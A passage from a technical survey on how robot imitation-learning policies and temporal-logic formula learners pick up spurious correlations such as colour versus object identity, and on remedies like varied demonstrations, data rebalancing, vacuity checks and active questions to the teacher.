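A learner that must fit every trace needs only one separating demonstration, but most experiments with varied demonstrations test neural networks that turn camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. A network fits its training data on the whole, so one counterexample doesn't make it discard an explanation. The number of demonstrations that break a correlation therefore matters, and a network learns some correlates more readily than others. These experiments can show that breaking correlations changes what a robot does, but not how many demonstrations a formula learner needs.

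### How combining datasets creates correlations

The 2025 study by Xing and colleagues begins with three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a coke can, a task that occurs only in a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning, which means that a policy's actions depend on features irrelevant to the task. They write u for the relevant factors, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for the irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint and the background. Shortcuts can arise when the two are not independent in the training data:

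p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v)

They identify two causes of spurious correlations in large robot datasets: little variety within each of the smaller datasets they combine, and large differences between those datasets. Suppose one team records mugs going to the sink in a white kitchen, and another records plates going to the shelf in a green kitchen. Neither the kitchen nor the task varies within a dataset, so the two aren't correlated there, but in the combined data the kitchen predicts the task perfectly.

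To measure the dependence, Xing and colleagues use 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)). H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor's value, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The result is 0 for independent factors and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that have no values in common, and in which u and v are independent, it equals

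4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets. The proof is short. Knowing u reveals which dataset a demonstration came from, which is worth one bit, and reveals nothing else about v, so I = 1. More variety within the datasets only raises the entropies in the denominator. With one task and one kitchen per team, C = 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common kitchens per team, C = 8 and it falls to 1/3.

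However, the one bit always remains. A formula learner that can use "or" could still learn the condition "if the robot is in any of the first team's four kitchens".

For datasets that share some values, a second theorem gives an upper bound of 1 − C / (C + 4 − K), where K is the sum of the shared values' probabilities. When the datasets share everything, K is 4 and the bound is 0. But the printed proof works only if each shared value is equally common in both datasets. Suppose both teams use both kitchens and both objects, but the first team chooses the white kitchen in 90% of its runs and, independently, the mug in 90%, while the second team chooses each in 10%. The bound is 0, but the true value is 0.32. Datasets can therefore share every value and still produce a spurious correlation if the proportions differ.

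The component datasets of Open X-Embodiment overlap little. Only 165 of its 182,158 distinct tasks occur in more than one of them. Some components also contain internal correlations. In one, people moved around in the background while the tasks changed, so the background predicted the task.

This is why adding a dataset can make a policy worse. A formula learner that fits every trace may also return a worse formula when given more data, even though more data can only shrink the set of formulas that fit. From the first team's runs, it might return F w, "visit the sink", which is right for mugs. The second team's runs rule out F w, so the learner has to add a condition. "If the robot holds a mug, visit the sink" and "if the kitchen is white, visit the sink" fit equally well.

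### Experiments with camera viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested their account on a simulated arm that had to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differed in where the bowl started. The two halves of each training set used different bowl positions and different ranges of camera viewpoints, and the test paired each half's bowl positions with the other half's viewpoints. Widening the range of viewpoints within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, took all three policies from complete failure to some success. People who scored the videos saw the shortcut behaviour fade before the policies began to succeed. Adding more bowl positions to each half also helped, except for the one policy that received no written instruction.

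The experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size, because Xing and colleagues chose the viewpoint ranges to find where behaviour changed. When they gave every task its own viewpoint, which raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one policy's success with swapped viewpoints fell to zero.

On a real robot arm, researchers trained the policy π₀ to move one object using views from a left camera and another using views from a right camera. As one remedy, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras. As another, they generated artificial images of each recording from the opposite viewpoint.

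| Training data | Shortcut score (0 to 1) | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| with a third object, both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| with artificial viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object helped even though each original object still appeared from only one camera. The new runs would also help in learning a formula if the left camera were a proposition, because they would refute "if the left camera is on, move the first object". They would not refute the narrower "if the left camera is on and the third object is absent, move the first object", so a learner that allows such conditions would need demonstrations showing each original object from both cameras.

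Digitally swapping objects between images also reduced the shortcut score, from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. A program could similarly recolour the mug in old recordings, but someone would still have to know that colour is irrelevant.

### Rebalancing the bookshelf data

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) removed demonstrations instead of adding them. In one task, a robot arm pulls a book from a shelf. A horizontal pull works if the book stands alone, but if another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically or the upper book falls.

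| Scene | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| book alone, white background | horizontal | 60 |
| book on top, white background | vertical | 20 |
| book on top, dark background | vertical | 40 |

The two pulls are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show the horizontal one. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, and it succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. After Agia and colleagues removed the half of the data that their method ranked lowest, a new policy trained on the rest succeeded in 84%.

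The ranking estimates how each demonstration contributed to the policy's successes and failures:

1. Run the trained policy, here 25 times, and give each run a return R of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. For each action a′ that the policy took in a situation s′, and each step (s, a) of a demonstration, estimate how much the log-probability of a′ would change if that step counted slightly more in training.
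3. Add up these influences for each run, multiply the sum by R, and average over the runs.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

The estimate in step 2 avoids retraining the policy for every demonstration:

influence = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(s, a)

The last term is the gradient of the training loss ℓ, which gives the direction that the demonstration step pulls the network's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the parameters. The first term converts the resulting shift into a change in the probability of a′. This probability is hard to compute for policies that refine noise into actions, so Agia and colleagues substitute a simpler quantity. If a demonstration has a total influence of 3 on a failed run and 1 on a successful run, its score is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1.

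In the bookshelf task, horizontal pulls in front of a white background received the low scores. A rival method, which trains a classifier to distinguish successful situations from failed ones, seems to have identified the book on top as the cause of failure because the failed runs had that in common. Removing demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the correlation. Another rival method favours consistent movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls and barely improved the policy.

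The original data were already enough for a formula learner that must fit every trace to reject "if the background is white, pull horizontally", because any of the 20 vertical pulls in front of a white background refutes it. Deleting demonstrations can't rule out any more formulas, and deleting those 20 would let the learner accept the spurious clause again. Rebalancing helps only a learner that tolerates errors. The clause fails in 20 of 120 demonstrations, or 17%, so a learner with κ = 0.25 could accept it. With 20 demonstrations of each kind, the clause would fail in a third of them, and the learner would have to reject it.

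### Varying the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) addresses the brake-light problem, in which an imitator relies on a by-product of the expert's earlier actions. The paper's method sets the starting state at random, records the expert, and uses a network to split each image into separate features. It keeps a feature if some variable of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature at the first step and to one of the expert's next few actions. It masks all other features so that the imitator never receives them. The method requires control over how each demonstration starts, but no success scores or further questions to the expert.

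The test uses the first step because later features and actions share earlier causes, so nearly all of them correlate. Even at the first step, a hidden factor could influence both the state and an irrelevant feature. Setting the state at random prevents this.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the method almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert, though it may leave a misleading feature unmasked. The proof assumes some technical continuity conditions and that the expert responds in the same way at every time step, within a fixed number of steps, and only to features that reflect the true state. They also prove that if the method finds a correct mask with ordinary starts, it also finds it with random starts. For one class of systems, random starts let it find correct masks that it would miss with ordinary starts.

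In both test tasks, a corner of the image showed the previous action. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, a square changed colour with the last push. In Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves to a target, the position of a red dot encoded the last two torques. The masked policies did much better than plain imitation on both tasks. They performed almost as well as policies given images with the corner covered by hand, though a gap remained on Reacher, probably because the network had not separated the features cleanly.

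The guarantee requires demonstrations from every possible starting state. If colour is part of the state, the mug task would need starts with blue mugs and red sponges, so the required data would already include demonstrations that separate colour from object type. The method's advantage is that nobody has to guess in advance which feature is misleading.

### Training a policy to follow its instruction

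In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (October 2026) changed the training rather than the demonstrations. They study policies that receive images and a written instruction. During training, an extra classifier learns to predict the task from the policy's visual features, while the part of the network that produces those features learns to make the prediction fail. The task information stays in the network, and a classifier trained afterwards can still recover it. But the features keep shifting during training, so the instruction becomes a more reliable indicator of the task than the visual features.

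The tests paired each of two tasks with its own cue and then swapped the cues. The table gives percentages before and after the change in training.

| Cue | Policy | Success, cues swapped | Followed the cue, cues swapped | Success, usual cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viewpoint (simulated) | SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| viewpoint (simulated) | MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| viewpoint (simulated) | π₀ | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
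| viewpoint (simulated) | π₀.₅ | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| cup colour (real) | SmolVLA-V1 | 57.5 → 87.5 | 17.5 → 0 | 95 → 90 |
| cup colour and background (real) | SmolVLA-V1 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 97.5 |

Before the change, SmolVLA never followed the wrong viewpoint and MiniVLA always did, although both were trained on the same demonstrations. The data alone therefore do not determine which shortcut a network learns. The change was also an unreliable remedy for π₀.₅, since the policy from one of three training runs still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Each row of real-robot figures comes from a single training run.

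The method needs no separating demonstrations for training, but it still needs them for tuning. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the extra classifier for each policy partly by that policy's success with swapped cues, and they describe tuning without such tests as an open problem. The method also needs at least two tasks and a source of information that competes with the cue. D1 and D2 show only one task and include no instruction, so the classifier would have nothing to predict.

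### One factor at a time or several together

Gao and colleagues tested policies trained on demonstrations collected with the L, Stair and Diagonal designs. In simulation they used five factors with ten values each, such as table texture and camera position. When two factors varied at test time, policies trained with only one of them varied mostly failed. All three designs performed nearly as well as full coverage, with 20 factor changes instead of 100. When all five factors varied, Stair was the only design that clearly beat random scenes, and the only one that improved much when the number of demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000. More demonstrations of a single scene hardly helped.

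A later experiment used a real robot arm to put a fork into a container. Each training set had 160 demonstrations, which in the L and Stair designs meant ten for each of 16 scenes. Some policies also learned from an older robot dataset.

| Design | Older data | New combinations, same kitchen | Two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| one scene | yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |
| L | yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
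| L | no | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Stair | yes | not tested | 31 of 40 |
| Stair | no | not tested | 0 of 40 |

Good results required both varied new demonstrations and a large amount of older data. The policies had the most trouble when two factors both affected the movement. With L and the older data, they succeeded in only 2 of 9 new combinations of fork position and table height, perhaps because these combinations required grasps that no demonstration had shown. A formula learner does not have this difficulty, because the labelling function discards the grasp.

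Qi and colleagues compared designs on three real tasks, using the same number of demonstrations for each design. Their own design devotes more demonstrations to factors that policies tend to ignore, such as the verb in the instruction, and also changes factors together. When the robot had to fetch a bun of a given colour from a given place, this design succeeded in 54% of 48 trials after 100 demonstrations, compared with 38% for random scenes and 23% for L. Even with 200 demonstrations, random scenes reached only 48% and L 38%. However, in one simulated test that varied verb and size, the new design scored 51% and random scenes 68%.

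With 100 demonstrations, covering all 16 combinations of colour and place also did worse than the selective design. Qi and colleagues attribute this to having only about six demonstrations per combination. A formula learner with reliable detectors doesn't face this trade-off between covering more combinations and repeating each one, because one trace per combination contains all the evidence it can use.

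In these experiments, variety helped when it paired familiar values in new ways and hurt when each new value came with its own task. The number of new pairings a policy needs depends on the policy and the cue. In the bookshelf experiment, the policy failed in more than half of its trials even though a quarter of the white-background demonstrations went against the correlation.

None of these studies learned a temporal formula. The closest tests of formula learners, by Shah's and Chou's groups, varied the order of waypoints, the starting position and the floor plan. Neither group tested whether a learner's output changes when colour and identity vary separately in the data instead of always coinciding.

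## Checking a learned formula and asking the teacher

A learner that has picked the wrong one of two tied formulas usually gives no sign of the mistake. D1 and D2 leave F m and F r tied, but a program can detect the tie from D1 and D2 alone. It can then list the doubtful clauses for the teacher, or ask about an execution that satisfies only one of the tied formulas.

### Swapping one proposition for another

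The check that takes the least work replaces one proposition in the learned formula with another throughout, and tests the result against every demonstration. Suppose the learner returned the intended formula, F m ∧ F w ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U w). It contains three of the five propositions, and each can be replaced by any of the other four, which makes 12 swaps.

| Proposition replaced | by m | by r | by d | by w | by s |
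|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m (mug) | – | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| w (sink) | fits | fits | fits | – | fits |
| s (shelf) | refuted | refuted | refuted | fits | – |

Nine of the 12 swaps fit both demonstrations, which is too many for a useful warning. Comparing the propositions step by step shortens the list. The propositions m and r agree at all ten steps of D1 and D2 combined, and no other pair agrees at more than six. By the substitution result, no formula can separate m from r on these data, so this swap belongs at the top of the list.

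The check works equally well if the learner returned F r, because the formula still fits the demonstrations when m replaces r. It can't show which of the two formulas is right. It also covers only propositions on the list, so it would miss a mug detector that responds to red.

Repeating the check after each new demonstration shows which swaps it rules out. If the teacher adds run A, in which the robot carries a blue mug to the sink and the shelf, five of the nine swaps remain. Four of them produce formulas looser than the intended one, so no correct run can refute them. The fifth replaces w with m and gives F m ∧ F s ∧ (¬s U m). To refute it, the teacher would need to show a correct run in which the robot reaches the shelf before picking up a mug.

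Deleting clauses instead of swapping propositions would be useless here, because a conjunction that fits the demonstrations still fits them after losing a clause. Every deletion would pass the check, whether or not the clause matters.

### Clauses that never had a chance to fail

A clause can also hold trivially in a demonstration. For example, "If the battery is low, charge at the next step" holds in any run where the battery is never low. Verification researchers call this vacuity, the subject of the paper by Gurfinkel and Chechik that defines positive and negative occurrences. The usual test replaces part of the formula with whatever makes the formula hardest to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference.

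The clause ¬w U d means "do not go to the sink until you have been at the doorway". It is hardest to satisfy when the robot is always at the sink, so we replace w with "true". The clause then holds only if d is true at step 0. D1 starts at the doorway, so it would satisfy ¬w U d regardless of when the robot was at the sink. The altered clause fails in D2, which starts away from the doorway.

Of the 11 precedence constraints that fit both demonstrations, only the four that put the doorway first hold vacuously in D1. A learner that required two non-vacuous demonstrations for every ordering would drop all four and keep ¬s U w. This is partly luck, because all four would have passed if the recording of D1 had started a moment earlier, with the robot still in the hall. F r passes in either case, because replacing r with "false" makes it fail in both runs.

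Tools that mine rules from software face the same problem. Texada, which searches program logs for temporal formulas, counts the points in a log where a formula could have failed and computes the share where it held. Daikon, which infers likely invariants from program runs, estimates the probability that a property would hold in the data by chance, and reports it only if that probability is below a limit. If chance is modeled as a fair coin and the limit is 1%, an order that holds in all of seven demonstrations passes. But a habit that a teacher keeps 95% of the time has a 70% chance of holding in all seven, so the test would usually classify it as a rule.

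For the colour, a record of the scene is more informative than the trace. If the robot always carries exactly one object and the teacher always picks the red mug, the trace is the same in all four kitchens below.

| Objects in the kitchen | Could F m have failed? | Could F r have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| red mug | no | no |
| red mug, red sponge | yes | no |
| red mug, blue mug | no | yes |
| red mug, blue sponge | yes | yes |

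Only the kitchen with the red sponge favours F m over F r. The kitchen with two mugs favours F r, or shows that the teacher has a favourite mug. If all the demonstrations come from the kitchen in the top row, neither clause has faced any test, and a program could report that without knowing which one the teacher meant. (The comparison with random behaviour by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turns this yes-or-no count into odds, but it needs a model of each kitchen.)

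### Asking about an execution on which the candidates disagree

Once a program detects that F m and F r are tied, it can construct a run that satisfies one but not the other and ask the teacher whether it is acceptable. Two of the runs described earlier, one with only a blue mug and one with only a red sponge, distinguish F m, F r, F m ∧ F r and F(m ∨ r), because each formula predicts a different pair of answers. A teacher who accepts the blue mug and rejects the sponge wants F m, and one who rejects both wants a mug and something red.

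This is much less work for the teacher than designing separating demonstrations, because the teacher doesn't have to suspect colour beforehand or perform a failure on purpose. To act the runs out, the robot needs a blue mug and a red sponge. If neither is in the house, it can use a picture or a sentence instead, such as "Would a blue mug be all right?"

Trying to construct the question can also expose a faulty detector. If the detector for m responds to red, the robot will find no object that it classifies as a mug but not as red, even with a blue mug on the table. A person who knows the mug is there would then know to check the detector.

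A single run can test many clauses. Run A breaks nine of the 12 unwanted clauses that fit D1 and D2, so if the teacher accepts it, the program can discard all nine after one question. If the teacher rejects it, the program learns only that at least one of the nine is required. The number of clauses to break in one run therefore depends on how likely each is to be required. If each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, a run that breaks seven of them is acceptable with probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%, which is close to an even split. If each has a 50% chance, the program should break one at a time.

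### Two demonstrations followed by questions

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) added questions of this kind to the Bayesian learner that counts clauses. The robot first computes a probability for each formula from two demonstrations. The chance that a run is acceptable is the total probability of the formulas it satisfies, and the robot looks for a run whose chance is as close as possible to 50%. It performs that run, the teacher judges it, and the robot uses the judgment to update the probabilities.

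One example has a table, a fork, a bowl and a plate. The robot is sure that the fork must stay off the table and the bowl must go on it, but it gives a 30% probability to a stricter formula in which the plate must go down before the bowl. The robot learns nothing from placing the plate and then the bowl, which satisfies both formulas, or from placing the fork, which violates both. The informative run is to place only the bowl, because that is acceptable only if the plate is optional.

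A robot that can't ask will choose the run with the plate, because it satisfies every candidate. This is sensible as long as such a run exists. In the mug example, the robot would fetch a red mug every time, but in a kitchen with only a blue mug, no run satisfies every candidate.

Shah and colleagues compared three ways of continuing after the two demonstrations: questions chosen as above, questions about random behaviour, and further demonstrations. The simulated task had up to five waypoints and five threats. For each number of additional executions from one to six, they ran 200 trials, each with a new target formula. Questions and further demonstrations made the learner about equally confident, but questions brought its belief closer to the true formula, and the gap widened with more executions. With demonstrations alone, the learner was often confident in a wrong belief. Shah and colleagues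 suggest that several identical demonstrations lead it to assign a high probability to an over-constrained formula. Doubling the credit for each extra clause would have this effect.

They also had people teach a real robot to set a table, each giving two demonstrations and answering three questions. When the task required every piece to go on the table, the true formula was the most probable for 14 of 21 participants. A second task required only the dinner plate and the bowl, left the fork and the knife optional, and ruled out the small plate. The true formula was the most probable for only two of the six participants in that task. Six people are too few for a firm comparison, but optional pieces should make the true formula harder to identify, because if someone happens to place the fork in both demonstrations, "eventually place the fork" fits both.

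The most probable formula was wrong for 11 of the 27 participants, but no participant saw the robot set the table incorrectly in the three test runs at the end. The test used the same table and the same five objects as the training, so an unnecessary clause about the fork did no harm. It would matter only if no fork were available.

The measure of closeness can also give a high score to a formula with a serious error. It divides the number of clauses that two formulas share by the number that appear in either. The mug formula with F r added scores 4/5 = 0.8 against the intended one, although it makes the task impossible in a kitchen with nothing red. The median scores in the user study were 0.87 and 0.78.

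This strategy may not reach the colour question early, because it asks about the runs the learner is least sure of, and a consistent correlation makes the learner more certain. After D1 and D2, the clause-counting learner favours F m ∧ F r over F m alone, and over F r alone, by 16 to 1, so it gives the blue-mug run only a 1 in 18 chance of being acceptable. If any other run is closer to 50%, the robot asks about that one first, and each further demonstration with a red mug delays the colour question. Shah and colleagues did not test propositions that always occur together.

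The teacher's answer may not settle the matter either, because the penalty for violating a formula has the two readings discussed earlier. If one violation cancels four doublings, a teacher who accepts the blue mug after D1 and D2 brings the odds from 16 to 1 down to even, and the robot has to ask again. Under the harsher reading, that one answer eliminates F r.

### Comparing the hypothesis with every rival

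Roy and Huang's method doesn't depend on the learner's confidence. Their program lists every formula up to a size limit that agrees with the labels so far, and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. It then picks a rival from the list, finds a trace on which the two disagree and asks the teacher for its label. The answer rules out one of the two, and the program deletes every formula that gives the wrong label. If no trace separates the two, they are equivalent, and the program deletes the rival without asking. It stops when no rivals remain. F r can't stay on the list just by being probable, because the program must eventually compare it with F m unless an earlier answer has already eliminated one of them.

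To find a separating trace, the program first scans a pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If none separates the formulas, it builds traces step by step, shortest first, and after each step rewrites both formulas into what the rest of the trace would have to satisfy. After the step {m}, for example, F m becomes "true" and F r remains F r. If the trace ends there, F m holds and F r fails, so {m} separates them. The program explores all continuations, but only finitely many pairs of rewritten formulas can arise, so the search must end. If it runs out of new pairs without finding a separating trace, the two formulas are equivalent.

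The shortest trace that distinguishes two formulas is not always a sensible question to ask. For the complete mug formula and its variant with F r, this trace has a single step, such as {m, w, s}, in which the robot holds a mug at the sink and at the shelf simultaneously. This would puzzle a teacher, so Roy and Huang also let the program search within a model of the environment and ask only about runs that can happen.

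They tested 36 target formulas, 20 with unrestricted traces and 16 in four simulated environments, with five runs for each target. Every run started with ten random labelled traces. When the program compared the hypothesis with every rival, it identified the target in all 180 runs, regardless of the order in which it considered the rivals. It needed 6.2 further questions on average with unrestricted traces and 2.5 in the environments. With unrestricted traces, the number rose from 0.6 for the smallest formulas to 10.9 for the largest. (The figure for the environments is probably too low. Some runs there ended with only five labelled traces in total, so the initial ten must have included repeats that the count leaves out.)

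The program needs to compare every rival. To reduce computation, one version considered only the first three rivals on its list and stopped if none of them led to a question. With the smallest formulas listed first, this version identified the target in 92 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces, but in only 40 of 80 runs in the environments. In each failure, the three rivals were equivalent to the hypothesis, so the program ran out of questions while real alternatives remained further down the list.

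#### When no possible run separates two formulas

When the program checks formulas within a model of an environment, it also deletes rivals that are equivalent to the hypothesis only in that environment. If the model describes the teacher's kitchen, where the only mug is also the only red object, the program keeps whichever of F m and F r it considered first and reports that it has identified the target. The model therefore has to include the objects and places that the robot will meet later, so whoever builds it has to think of including blue mugs.

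#### What the experiment leaves out

The teacher in all these runs was a program that evaluated the target formula on each trace, so every answer was correct. A single wrong answer would permanently remove the target from the list. Roy and Huang name human users and noisy labels as future work.

The program also received the target's size to within one. With the size limit at 9 and only three propositions, one run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The mug formula has size 9 even without the redundant F w, and its list has five propositions, so the full search would be larger. Searching only the conjunctive template, with its 30 clauses, is more practical for a task like this.

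#### Questions without a labelling function

All these methods assume that the program can already distinguish a mug from a sponge. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. Its program is given only the grid cell the robot occupies, and has to work out both the label of each cell and the stages of the task. It compares what an expert would do after two different histories that end in the same cell. If the expert's action probabilities differ, the histories must have brought the task to different stages. The program gives priority to pairs of histories that about half of its remaining candidates assign to the same stage, because a difference would eliminate those candidates.

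In a task that required patrolling four rooms in order, the program started with 1,152 candidates. With the larger of two sample sizes, it narrowed them to the 36 correct solutions in 29 of 30 trials. These solutions differ only in how they name the stages and labels. When the pairs were chosen at random, 378 candidates remained on average. A human teacher could not easily replace the expert, because the program needs exact action probabilities, which people can't supply.

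### Hints about the formula

A label shows whether a run is acceptable but not why, so Roy and Huang also let the program ask questions such as "Is something required missing?" or "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" If the teacher says yes, the program asks which events. In their delivery example, the learner needed 16 labels with the hint that a delivery must follow every pickup, and 20 without it.

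Across all targets, correct hints about the type of requirement reduced the number of labels by 10% with unrestricted traces and by 16% in the environments. Those percentages count the labels on the ten initial traces. With unrestricted traces, the hints saved 1.6 of the 6.2 questions asked after those ten, or about a quarter.

What a wrong hint does depends on how the program uses it. If hints only change the order in which the program considers rivals, a wrong one is harmless, and the program still identified every target. If the program first searches only the formulas that match the hint, a wrong hint about the type of requirement reduced success to 74 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces and 43 of 80 in the environments. A wrong hint about specific events reduced it to 58 of 100. (At least one of these failures is trivial, because the returned formula differs from the target only on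 the empty trace.)

Correlated propositions make a wrong hint especially hard to correct. Suppose the teacher says "the robot has to pick up the red one", and the program restricts its search to formulas that require F r. D1 and D2 fit F r, so the restricted list isn't empty and the program has no reason to widen it. All the formulas on that list reject a run with only a blue mug. Since no two of them disagree about such a run, the program never asks about it. The one question that could expose the wrong hint is therefore the one the program has no reason to ask. (In the actual program the hint constrains the formulas only on short traces, so a longer run could still slip through.)

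#### Janaka

Gupta and colleagues start from a written explanation instead of a menu of questions. Their tool, Janaka, prompts a language model with the traces and the explanation to produce five formulas. Janaka scores each formula by how well it fits the traces. If none scores high enough, it replaces random pieces of the best ones with blanks and uses a constraint solver to fill them in a way that maximises the fit.

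They tested it on 17 formulas, and 16 of the results adequately expressed the original intention. In 12 cases, the solver improved on what the language model had produced alone. The language models produced hardly any useful formulas without the explanation, and the solver found nothing useful within its time limit when it had no template from the language model.

However, improving a formula's fit to the traces does not always make it match the explanation better. One target described a home security system that checks for motion after a door or window opens. The solver's repair raised the fit from 1.72 to 4.97, but people's rating of how well the formula matched the intention fell from 3.75 to 2.50 out of 5.

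In the mug example, m and r have the same value at every step, so F m and F r get the same score, even on a graded scale, and only the teacher's explanation can distinguish them. If the teacher writes "fetch a mug", the language model will probably propose F m. But each piece of the formula has a 20% chance of becoming a blank, and if m becomes one, the solver can fill it with r without lowering the score.

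Gupta and colleagues assume the explanation already mentions the propositions that matter. They wrote their test explanations by hand from the true formulas, so none was wrong or incomplete. If a teacher wrote "fetch the red thing", the formula F r would fit the traces perfectly, and Janaka would accept it without calling the solver.

A teacher who can write logic could also add requirements directly. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) let a demonstrator supplement a recording with a formula such as "don't tip the cup until you are close to the bowl", and train the robot's movement to satisfy it. This adds requirements that were missing from the demonstrations but doesn't remove spurious ones, so a formula that contains F r would still contain it after the teacher added F m.

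### Pointing and looking

Two recent methods obtain similar information without a written explanation. Both train policies that act on camera images, so they provide only indirect evidence about formula learners.

In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) describe a robot learning to fetch a cup that stands next to a bowl in every demonstration. The robot might instead learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl. They prove that if the inputs are correlated, infinitely many linear policies fit the demonstrations equally well, though the proof needs an exact linear relation between the inputs. A weaker correlation still leaves a single best fit, but finding it takes more data. This result is the counterpart for policies of the substitution result.

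In their remedy, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, or names those objects aloud during the demonstration. A program then blacks out everything else in the image, and the policy learns from what is left. Afterwards, a second network learns to extract the same features from the complete image, so the trained robot doesn't need the markers or the spoken names.

In a simulated test, the policy had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right side of the table during training. With 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while five other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The markers may not be the only reason for this difference, because the second network also trained on additional images of randomly arranged scenes with the block's position marked.

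Dai and colleagues assume that the teacher identifies the right objects. If the teacher forgets one, the program blacks it out, and the policy learns to do without it. A marker can separate the cup from the bowl because they are in different places. But even a correct marker can't separate a mug from its colour, because the part of the image left after the blackout is still red.

GABRIL, the gaze method of Banayeeanzade and colleagues, requires even less of the teacher. An eye tracker records where the expert looks, and training penalises the network if its activity is concentrated elsewhere in the image. On 15 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, GABRIL scored on average 27% higher than plain imitation. The best of the other methods that used gaze as a training penalty scored 13% higher. GABRIL's gain varied by game and was close to zero in two of them. In simulated driving,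 the score rose by about eight points on both familiar and new routes.

The method assumes that irrelevant features don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that even experts get distracted, and they discarded the episodes where this happened, so their results don't show what misleading gaze would do. They also write that the method is not designed for copycat problems, where the misleading cue is spread over time. It worked with the displayed action because the action appeared as a symbol in one place, and players had no reason to look at it.

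A formula learner could use gaze to rank the propositions on its list, but this would fail in two ways in the running example. A teacher who picks up a red mug looks at the mug and its colour in the same glance, so gaze can't separate the two. And someone who steers a robot through a doorway has to watch the doorway whether or not it is part of the task.
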